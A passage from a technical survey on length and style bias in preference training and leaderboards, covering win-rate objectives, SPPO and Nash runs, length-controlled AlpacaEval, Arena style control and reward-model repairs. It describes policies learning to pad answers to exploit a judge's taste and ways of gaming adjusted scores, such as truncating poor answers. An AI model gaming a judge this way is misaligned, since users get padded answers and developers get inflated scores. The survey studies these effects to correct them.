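Training on the win rate removes some causes of excessive length. DPO can take the shortcut of making every token more likely when the winning responses are longer, and it tends to shift probability to responses that no judge has compared. A policy trained on its win rate writes new responses, which a judge compares with the anchor's, so neither error affects the optimum if the judge is sound.

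The judge's taste is a different kind of error, because it is part of the preference probability that the objective averages. Let $W_Q$ be the win rate according to a judge who looks only at quality, $\pi_Q$ the policy that maximises it, $\pi_J$ the policy that maximises the biased judge's win rate, and $\pi$ the policy that training actually produces. Then

$$W_Q(\pi_Q) - W_Q(\pi) = \big[W_Q(\pi_Q) - W_Q(\pi_J)\big] + \big[W_Q(\pi_J) - W_Q(\pi)\big].$$

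The first bracket is the loss due to the judge's bias, and the second is the effect of falling short of the objective. In the example, when answers are compared on quality, always writing the concise answer wins 56% of the time against the reference policy, and always writing the padded one wins 44%. The bias lowers the win rate by 12 points, and a better optimiser cannot reduce that loss.

The second bracket can be negative. A policy that stops at 77% padded answers wins 47% by quality, compared with 44% for a policy that optimises the biased objective perfectly. Poor optimisation, which Zhang and Ranganath identify as the main weakness of win-rate training, can therefore protect quality by accident. They recommend training from several random seeds and choosing saved versions of a DPO model by win rate, but this works only with a sound judge, and with this one it would select the most padded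 model.

### Can the developer choose a better judge?

In Zhang and Ranganath's account, the judge's preferences depend on the setting in which the developer chooses to collect labels. They could therefore reply that if the judge in one setting likes padding, the developer should collect labels in another. With a judge who looked only at quality, the same training with $\beta = 0.1$ would make the concise answer 77% of the output.

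Nor does the judge have to be perfect. Suppose answers of every length are available and quality declines smoothly as padding accumulates, so that an answer of $L$ tokens has quality $1-(L-100)^2/80{,}000$. This gives 1 at 100 tokens and 0.5 at 300, as before. If the judge adds $b$ per hundred tokens, the highest-scoring answer has

$$L = 100 + 400\,b \quad\text{tokens, and the loss of quality is}\quad 2b^2.$$

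With $b=0.5$ the policy writes 300 tokens and loses 0.5 points of quality. With $b=0.25$ it writes 200 tokens and loses 0.125 points, and with $b=0.1$ it writes 140 tokens and loses 0.02 points. Halving the judge's bias removes three-quarters of the quality loss, so even a moderately less biased judge helps considerably.

It is hard to know which judge is better. Human judges often reject padding in controlled tests but like lists, and several machine judges favour length. Developers cannot use win rates to choose between judges, because each judge's win rate reflects that judge's own preferences. Preference data alone cannot show that a judge likes padding. For that, a developer needs pairs in which the better answer is known for some other reason, such as a mathematical solution that anyone can check.

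Checking a repaired judge is even harder. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses, including win rate, can always show whether a repair removed a bias or replaced it with another. Developers can choose their judge, but they need evidence for that choice that the win-rate framework does not supply.

Work on self-play has reached a similar point from the practical side. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, examined PairRM, a small model that compares two responses directly, and found that it often predicted a near-certain win when the responses meant almost the same thing. Training then pushed the policy to separate answers that hardly differed. Their remedy moves the judge's probability towards one half according to how similar the responses are. For a single pair it amounts to

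$$P_c = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\big(P-\tfrac12\big),$$

where $S$ is the similarity of the two responses in meaning, from 0 to 1, according to a separate model. They prove that the corrected probabilities still define a constant-sum game, so the theory of the equilibrium carries over.

The correction changes the judge's signal, not the objective, which supports the view that the judge is what needs fixing. It would help only partly with padding. If the padded and concise answers have a similarity of 0.8, the padded answer's chance of winning falls from 62% to 52%, so it is still more likely to win. The formula also weakens preferences that should be strong, because a correct solution and one with a single wrong digit are also similar in meaning.

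### What happened to length in Nash and self-play training

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues introduced Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the policy competes against a blend of its current and initial versions, and they tested Nash learning on summaries of Reddit posts. Because the game is symmetric, one model can also play both sides. Swamy and colleagues used this approach in their 2024 method, SPO, and argued that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium.

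Later methods applied the idea to general chat models. Wu and colleagues introduced self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes five responses to a prompt, and PairRM compares them with one another. A response's average probability of winning is an estimate of its win rate against $\pi_t$. Training then adjusts the new policy so that

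$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} \;\approx\; \eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big),$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimated win rate and $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. Responses that win more than half the time become more likely, and the others less likely. For a fair comparison with earlier work on repeated DPO, which used one pair per prompt, Wu and colleagues trained on only the best and worst of the five.

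Direct Nash optimisation, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces this loss with DPO's. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reported 2024 runs of an independent implementation. GPT-4o rated five responses from the model alongside one of its own, and pairs whose ratings differed enough became training data.

The table gives average response lengths in characters on AlpacaEval before training and after three rounds. The two groups of researchers evaluated with different opponents and judges, so the win rates are comparable only within each group's results.

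| Method and starting model | Length before | Length after | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral 7B | 1,676 | 2,163 | 14.7% → 31.0% | 17.1% → 28.5% |
| SPPO, Llama 3 8B | 1,899 | 2,066 | 22.6% → 39.9% | 22.9% → 38.8% |
| Repeated DPO, Mistral 7B | 1,676 | 2,189 | 14.7% → 23.4% | 17.1% → 22.3% |
| Repeated IPO, Mistral 7B | 1,676 | 2,760 | 14.7% → 22.5% | 17.1% → 20.1% |
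| Direct Nash, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,237 | 3,786 | 35.5% → 48.3% | 31.7% → 45.3% |
| Direct Nash, Mistral 7B (older version) | 1,375 | 7,506 | 5.5% → 18.5% | 6.8% → 18.4% |

Responses grew in every case, by between 9% and 446%. Wu and colleagues trained SPPO and repeated DPO on the same prompts with the same judge, and the two models' average response lengths ended within 26 characters of each other. SPPO had the higher win rates. Their description of SPPO's growth as more moderate than DPO's is based on a comparison with a DPO model from another company, Snorkel, whose responses averaged 2,736 characters.

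SPPO's restraint probably comes more from short training than from its objective. Wu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000, equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.001. In the padded-answer example, an exact update with that value would eliminate the concise answer in the first round. But they made only one pass through about 20,000 prompts per round, which leaves the policy far from the result of an exact update.

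One of their results also makes it less clear that the judge's preference explains the growth in length. When PairRM picked the best of 16 responses from the original Mistral model, the average length fell from 1,676 to 1,529 characters. PairRM therefore seems to have favoured slightly shorter responses from that model, and weak optimisation against it should have shortened the output, but SPPO training lengthened it. The training prompts differed from those in AlpacaEval, which may explain some of the difference. SPPO's loss, like DPO's, also uses a sum of log ratios over tokens, so the growth may come partly from the loss.

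In the direct Nash runs, the loss alone can't explain why responses grew longer. When Tsai and colleagues applied the same DPO loss once to stored pairs, Llama's responses averaged 2,173 characters, slightly below the starting point, and Mistral's averaged 1,465. Imitation of GPT-4o doesn't explain the growth either, since GPT-4o's answers to the third round's training prompts averaged 1,446 characters, while Mistral's averaged 2,951.

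These runs also test, on a small scale, the advice to choose a different judge. GPT-4o was told to rate conciseness as well as relevance and correctness, yet responses grew longer. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the rater cut Llama's final response length from 3,786 to 3,185 characters, still 42% above the starting length. With Mistral Large as the rater, Mistral's responses reached 7,699 characters. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and results may vary widely between runs. A separate run of the full procedure on Llama, in a different configuration, ended at 5,324 characters.

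Tsai and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write some of the training answers, rate the candidates, serve as an opponent and judge the final comparison. As in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, any preference that GPT-4o passed on in training would also have raised the final score. The length-controlled win rates rose too, which suggests real improvement, but Tsai and colleagues have not validated the length adjustment for answers as long as Mistral's.

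Extra regularisation does not reliably shorten responses. *RSPO* (2025) extends SPPO with penalties for moving away from a reference policy. The usual KL penalty averages over the trained policy's responses, and strengthening it came with longer responses, contrary to what the drift formula for reward-model training would suggest. A penalty that averages over the reference policy's responses shortened them but also reduced the win rate. In these experiments, SPPO's length-controlled win rate began to fall in the third round, and the usual KL penalty lessened the decline.

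None of these studies varied the judge's bias toward longer responses while holding everything else fixed, so they cannot show how much of the growth in length that bias caused. They do show that replacing a Bradley–Terry reward with a preference game was not enough to keep responses from getting longer.

### Many slight preferences against a few strong ones

A preference dataset usually combines the choices of many people, and the combination can favour length even when those who care most about the outcome want accuracy. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions they received.

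They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that dates from the eighteenth century. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible responses, compared equally often, the Borda count of response $a$ is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a\succ b),$$

where $P$ is the share of labellers who prefer $a$ to $b$. This is the win rate of $a$ against an anchor that writes every response equally often. Ordinary reward modelling therefore already ranks responses by a win rate when labellers disagree, and making the win rate an explicit objective would not change how it combines their votes.

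To illustrate the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns from their votes to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college.

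A padded answer can win in the same way. Suppose 85% of users don't rely on the details, and rate a padded answer 0.05 and an accurate one 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 15% do rely on them, and rate the accurate answer 1 and the padded one 0. We assume that a rating gap of 0.1 corresponds to log-odds of 1, as in the earlier example of disagreement between users. Each member of the majority then chooses the padded answer 62% of the time, as the biased judge did, while the minority almost always chooses the accurate one. The padded answer wins 53% of all comparisons, although the accurate answer's average rating is three and a half times as high (0.15 against 0.0425).

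Plain win rate, its logit version and the Nash game all favour the padded answer here, since all three start from the same 53%. The accurate answer would win only if the minority grew beyond about 20% of users. At about 20%, the votes would be evenly split, although the accurate answer's average rating would be nearly five times the padded answer's. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove their limit on every method that has one comparison from each user.

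A developer who knew each user's own probabilities could do better by averaging the log-odds across users. The padded answer would then score $0.85 \times 0.5 - 0.15 \times 10 \approx -1.1$, so the accurate one would be preferred. But this requires many comparisons from each user and a record of who made them. Taking the logit of the pooled votes doesn't achieve the same thing, because pooling discards the strength of the minority's preference.

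Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count does rank responses by average benefit when the variation between users follows the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. The case of the mild majority and the strongly affected minority violates that condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be a safeguard, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous. In general, a developer cannot tell from comparisons which of these situations they face.

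The Nash game's better worst-case guarantee comes from correcting a different problem. In another of Gölz and colleagues' constructions, nearly all the comparisons are between answer A or B and a third answer, C, which the reference policy almost never produces. Nearly everyone rates A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, but 5 users in 10,000 rate B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B nearly always lose to C, so these few users are enough to give B a higher win rate than A. The fitted reward then ranks B above A, although A's average rating is 200 times as high.

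If a tight KL limit keeps the policy from writing C, RLHF selects B. Nash learning compares A with B directly and selects A, which wins 73% of the time. This corrects an error caused by which pairs the dataset contains. It does not correct the preference for the padded answer, because that answer wins the direct comparison. The construction also requires an extreme mismatch between the data and the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the pairs come from the reference policy.

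Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that labellers disagree about the response. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher on 25% of prompts designed to provoke one. One version of the new model did so on 32% of these prompts when it ranked responses by their average scores, but on only 13% when it ranked them by the bottom of their distributions. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions remained at 66%.

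Such a model might flag a padded answer that most users mildly like and a few strongly reject, but it would not flag padding that every labeller likes slightly, because their scores would agree.

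## Adjusting the win rate for length and style

When a judge is known to be biased, an evaluator can estimate how much length or style contributed to its judgments and subtract that contribution. Benchmarks and public rankings have used this kind of correction since 2024. It requires no new judgments, but it depends on an assumption about why longer answers win.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

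AlpacaEval's original developers did not control for length, because people in the data they examined also preferred longer answers. But once the benchmark became a public ranking, models could gain much more from wordiness than they probably would have with human judges. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of its opponent, a version of GPT-4 Turbo.

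They fitted a logistic regression that explains the judge's preferences with three terms:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\Big(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the opponent, and $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of their answers to prompt $x$. The formula divides the length difference by $s$, its standard deviation across prompts. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, each further increase in length counts for less. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly extra length is associated with winning. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the opponent, and the $\psi$ values let the effect of that difficulty vary between models.

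Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate:

$$\mathrm{WinRate}_{\mathrm{LC}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

For example, suppose a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is −0.4, $\phi_m$ is 0.8 and the prompt term is zero. The length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.61$, so the judge prefers the model 55% of the time. Removing the length term lowers this to 40%.

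As with an unadjusted win rate, a model's adjusted score against itself is 50%, and if it scores 40% against an opponent, the opponent scores 60% against it. Dubois and colleagues estimated the prompt difficulties once and fitted the other terms separately for each model, so that adding a new model would not change the published scores of the others.

### Testing the correction

Dubois and colleagues checked whether a model could still raise its score by writing more. They told several models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. Each cell of the table gives the ordinary win rate, followed by the length-controlled one after the arrow.

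| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction about length | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

Across the models they tested, the standard deviation of the three scores, relative to their size, fell from about 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a more detailed answer can be better.

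Correcting for length mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The win rate of a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model gained 20 places. A model from Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. All these models are now obsolete, so their scores are useful only as evidence about the method.

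The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena didn't start correcting its own votes for length until later in 2024. The higher correlation therefore suggests that AlpacaEval had rewarded length more than Arena's voters did, but it doesn't show that the voters were unbiased.

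This kind of correction creates new ways to cheat. Someone could cut a model's poor answers to a few characters and leave its best answers at full length. The short answers would nearly always lose, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on the size of $\phi_m$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term where it can. This lowered the length-controlled win rate of the manipulated answers to 12.2%.

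The penalty could also leave some length bias uncorrected. If a model pads every answer by a similar amount, the length term hardly varies from prompt to prompt, and the regression cannot easily distinguish it from the model term. The penalty then favours attributing the effect of the padding to the model itself. The verbosity tests suggest that this wasn't a large problem for ordinary models, but a developer could exploit it deliberately. Tricks unrelated to length can also work. Researchers later obtained high length-controlled win rates with a program that gave the same uninformative output for every instruction.

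Dubois and colleagues compared two simpler corrections. The first averages the win rate on prompts where the model wrote more than its opponent with the win rate on prompts where it wrote less. It had a correlation of 0.95 with Arena, but truncating poor answers raised the score by 40.8 points. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It had a correlation of 0.96, and truncation raised the score by only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the length-controlled version. But its score has no clear interpretation as the result of a comparison.

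### Style and tone on Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes how the research group that founded Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes in August 2024. Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model has a strength $u$. LMSYS added the style of the two answers to the regression:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(u_A - u_B + \sum_k c_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalize}\Big(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\Big).$$

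Here $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in answer A, such as its number of tokens or headers, and $c_k$ is the feature's coefficient. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so before normalisation, the difference between 20 and 40 tokens counts as 0.33, while that between 500 and 520 counts as only 0.02. Ranking by the strengths $u$ then removes the estimated effect of style.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the adjustment. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The table compares the coefficients from both years and from a version that leaves out length and formatting.

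| Feature | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | – | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
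| Very positive tone | – | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. If normalising means measuring each feature in standard deviations, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises an even chance of winning to about 56%. The same advantage in headers raises it to less than 51%.

These small formatting coefficients are larger when the regression leaves out length. In 2024, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS controlled only for formatting, compared with 0.031 when it also controlled for length. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so a regression that includes both features divides their overlapping effect between them.

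Formatting can also strongly affect a particular model's rank. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th place when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone and to 10th when it controlled for both. Controlling for both moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th, GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. The following year, adding controls for tone and emojis lowered the rank of Grok-3 and of the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose.

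Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative responses also beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask a model to insult them for fun and reward it when it does. In those conversations, a correction that treats tone as irrelevant to quality would penalise the model for following the user's instruction.

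### Arena's corrections in 2026

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Arena's *FAQ* says the company still uses a Bradley–Terry model with added style features. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published in 2025 when the company was called LMArena, found that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time. It lists token and Markdown counts as the features for style control, but not tone.

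According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search ranking has used the plain Bradley–Terry model by default since August 2025, because style affects votes differently when models search the web. This suggests that Arena's other rankings correct for style by default.

In May 2026, Arena began turning 10% of conversations with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and counting the resulting votes. In these votes, the response on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression behind its text, vision, search and document rankings.

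Correcting for position is easier to defend than correcting for length. Moving an answer from the left of the screen to the right doesn't change its content, so any effect on the vote is an error. Making an answer longer usually does change its content, so some of the effect on the vote may be justified.

Arena has also trained a reward model to stand in for voters when a new language model appears. It scores responses, converts the score differences into votes and combines them with human votes using the usual ranking method. Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 between these early scores and later results from human votes. Since the reward model learns to predict human votes, it should also learn voters' tastes in style, and a close match with the votes would not show that those tastes are biases.

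### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking based on people's everyday use of the company's chat application. During a conversation, the application sometimes asks the user to compare an answer from the current model with one from another model. Longer responses won more often. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

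Scale AI controls for differences in length, Markdown formatting and loading time. It also controls for whether a response appeared on the left and whether its model was already part of the conversation. With all the style controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th place and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 8th, while GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st. Length accounted for much of the change in rankings, since controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash down to 10th.

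The control for loading time is harder to justify. Users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer. But models that reason before answering take longer partly because they do more work, and on difficult prompts, Claude models with extended thinking beat those without it. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th place, and some of that drop may come from removing a real advantage. With all the controls together, the model ranked 3rd.

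The three rankings also measure length differences in different ways. Scale AI uses the difference in tokens, Arena divides that difference by the combined length, and AlpacaEval makes the effect of length level off as the difference grows. Scale AI's measure is the same for a pair with 100 and 300 tokens as for a pair with 2,100 and 2,300, while Arena's is 11 times as large for the first pair. Evaluators who agree on correcting for length can therefore still differ on how much credit a long answer loses.

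### What the regression cannot separate

Dubois and colleagues distinguish a model's direct effect on the judgment from its indirect effect through length. Setting the length term to zero should leave only the direct effect. This treats the whole indirect effect as undesirable, but a model may win with longer answers because they include information the user needs. In that case, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of quality.

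Length and winning can also have a common cause. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning on a difficult question, which makes the answer longer and more likely to be correct. A regression without a measure of correctness would attribute part of the win to length, even though length didn't cause it.

The correction can also be too small. Suppose that for every hundred tokens, the judge adds 0.5 but padding usually lowers quality by 0.25. A regression without a measure of quality finds only the net effect, 0.25. For the earlier pair of a 300-token padded answer and a 100-token concise one, the correction would then lower the padded answer's chance of winning from 62% to 50%. A judge that considered only quality would choose it 38% of the time.

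Any style feature that the regression does not measure still affects the model's estimated strength. A model that wins through flattery, jargon or unjustified confidence keeps that advantage unless the feature correlates with one of the controls. Controlling for more features reduces this problem but increases the risk of removing something useful, as with the requested insults. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and has said that it wants to run randomised trials that change length or formatting directly.

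### Comparing answers of equal length

Hu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's preference for long answers was a preference for information. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than not. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. But when the writing instructions did not ask for repetition or unrelated details, GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones.

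The paper that introduced the AdapAlpaca benchmark argues that evaluators should match the lengths of the answers before the judge compares them. The benchmark has five sets of reference answers written by GPT-4, each covering a 200-word range, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each test answer with a reference answer from the same range.

Hu and colleagues also asked people to judge some of the comparisons. The table gives the win rates of three sets of GPT-4 answers written under different instructions. The ordinary reference answers have no set length.

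| Instructions to GPT-4 | Ordinary reference: people | Ordinary reference: GPT-4 as judge | Length-controlled | Matched reference: people | Matched reference: GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable because it differs from people's judgments by 7 to 24 points. This comparison is unfair because the length-controlled figure estimates the win rate if the answers were equally long, while the people were comparing answers of different lengths. Their judgments of the length-matched answers are a better standard, and the length-controlled figures differed from those by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

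Even by this fairer standard, the correction went too far in all three cases. It overrated the concise answers and underrated the detailed ones. For the last set, it erased the improvement over GPT-4's ordinary answers, although people still preferred the last set 59% of the time at similar lengths. However, the two methods don't measure exactly the same thing, because the length-controlled win rate estimates how the test answer would do at the reference's length, while AdapAlpaca changes the reference instead.

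On these prompts, people liked detail about as much as GPT-4 did. Moving from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 51 points with human judges and by 50 with GPT-4. Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that people usually rejected the longer of two versions, but the researchers had tried to lengthen the text without changing its substance. People seem to value additional information much more than additional words. They may still mistake quantity for thoroughness, so these results don't prove that they are right to prefer every longer answer.

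Length matching has its own weaknesses. The ranges are 200 words wide, so a 30-word answer may be compared with a 190-word one. GPT-4 also had to write the references to a set length, which may have made some of them worse. Unlike a regression, the method requires the judge to make new comparisons.

Hu and colleagues used it to check how much of DPO's benefit came from longer answers. DPO lengthened the answers of three Tulu 2 models by 39% to 45%.

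| Model size | Gain from DPO, ordinary reference | Gain from DPO, matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

After matching, 68% to 84% of the gain in percentage points remained. This may overstate the share that remained, because all the win rates were below 20%. In log-odds, 53% to 67% remained. By either measure, length explains only part of DPO's gain.

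### Asking for a length

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many prompts do not specify how long the answer should be. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages. Adding a word limit to the prompt resolves this ambiguity, while correcting the score afterwards does not.

The researchers added length limits to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. For each prompt, they collected answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, then used the shortest as the baseline and its length as the limit. A model being tested lost automatically if its answer exceeded the limit. Otherwise, a language model compared its answer with the baseline without seeing the limit.

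One version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of the prompts and Claude 3 Opus on 37%. Llama 3 70B exceeded it on only 10% and had the highest win rate of the standard models, at 38.5%. These models are old, and their violation rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Under this rule, an answer within the limit cannot be longer than the opponent's, so a judge's preference for length can only favour the opponent or have no effect. Models can no longer gain by exceeding the limit, but writing right up to it can still help them, even when half as many words would be enough.

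The paper also uses word limits for training. If the preferred response in a pair is longer than the rejected one, the researchers make a copy of the pair with a limit between the two lengths. The longer response breaks this limit, so it is relabeled as rejected. A second copy has a limit that both responses meet and keeps the original label. Training on these copies and the original pairs teaches the model that the right length depends on the request. The labels for prompts without a limit do not change, so any length bias in them remains.

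### Training on the corrected preference

Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers could also use their correction in RLHF. Let $P$ be the original judge's probability of preferring $y$ to $y_0$, and let $d(y,y_0)$ measure how much longer $y$ is. The corrected probability is

$$P_c(y \succ y_0\mid x) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{logit}\,P(y \succ y_0\mid x) - \phi\,d(y,y_0)\big).$$

If $d$ changes sign when the two responses trade places, as all three rankings' length measures do, the corrected probabilities of the two possible outcomes still add up to one. $P_c$ therefore describes the preferences of a possible judge, and training on it means maximising

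$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[h\big(P_c(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\big].$$

This is the win-rate objective of Zhang and Ranganath with a different judge. Their theorem applies equally to $P_c$ and $P$, and gives no reason to prefer either.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, with $d$ as the plain difference in length, the logit version of the objective is the original reward minus $\phi$ times the response's length, up to a constant. Park and colleagues added the same length penalty to DPO. Choosing how much to correct the judge therefore also sets the size of the penalty.

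The next table shows what depends on that decision. In both cases, a 300-token answer competes with a 100-token answer, and in a regression each extra hundred tokens adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning. In the first case, this effect arises because the judge likes length itself. In the second, the judge cares only about quality, and longer answers are usually more useful. Training uses plain win rate with $\beta = 0.1$. The starting policy, which is also the anchor, writes the two answers equally often.

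| | The judge likes length | Longer answers are usually more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the short answer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quality of the long answer | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Long answer wins, original judge | 62% | 62% |
| Long answer wins, corrected judge | 38% | 38% |
| Average quality before training | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Average quality after training, original judge | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| Average quality after training, corrected judge | 0.89 | 1.11 |

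The comparisons are identical in the two cases, but the correction improves the policy in one and worsens it in the other. Subtracting the effect of length therefore relies on an assumption about what causes that effect, and the preference data do not show the cause.

A correction that works for ranking finished models may fail when a policy trains against it. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 per hundred extra tokens, and the correction levels off as AlpacaEval's does, with $s = 200$ tokens and $\phi = 1.31$. For a response 200 tokens longer than its opponent, the judge's bonus is 1.0 and the correction removes all of it. For a response 1,000 tokens longer, the bonus is 5.0 and the correction removes only 1.3. Tests on stored responses could miss this problem because few of them may be that long, but the policy can learn to write responses of that length.

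Comparing an answer with a padded copy of it can help a developer decide how much to subtract. If the judge adds 0.2 per hundred tokens for length alone in these comparisons, the developer should subtract 0.2, even if the regression on ordinary comparisons gives 0.5.

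## Removing the bias during training, and where it goes next

Adjusting a win rate changes how evaluators rank a model but doesn't shorten its answers. To get shorter answers, developers have to change what training rewards, and most published methods do this by repairing the reward model. These repairs usually weaken the bias they target. Lamparth and colleagues ask what happens to a model's other traits when developers train it on the repaired reward.

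### Where the repairs act

The simplest repair is the length penalty, a fixed charge per token. Other methods first estimate how the reward depends on length.

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two output heads. Training pushes one head to correlate with length and the other not to. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the other. As Lamparth and colleagues recount, ODIN policies outscored ordinary ones at the same response length, but two later re-implementations found no advantage. One compared the policies at different lengths. In the other, the ODIN policy did worse than the model it started from, so the training run may have failed.

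Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the reward model's scores without changing the model itself. They estimate the average score at each length from responses of similar length, then subtract it. In their DPO runs, this raised the length-controlled win rate by about 7 to 9.5 points, according to Lamparth and colleagues.

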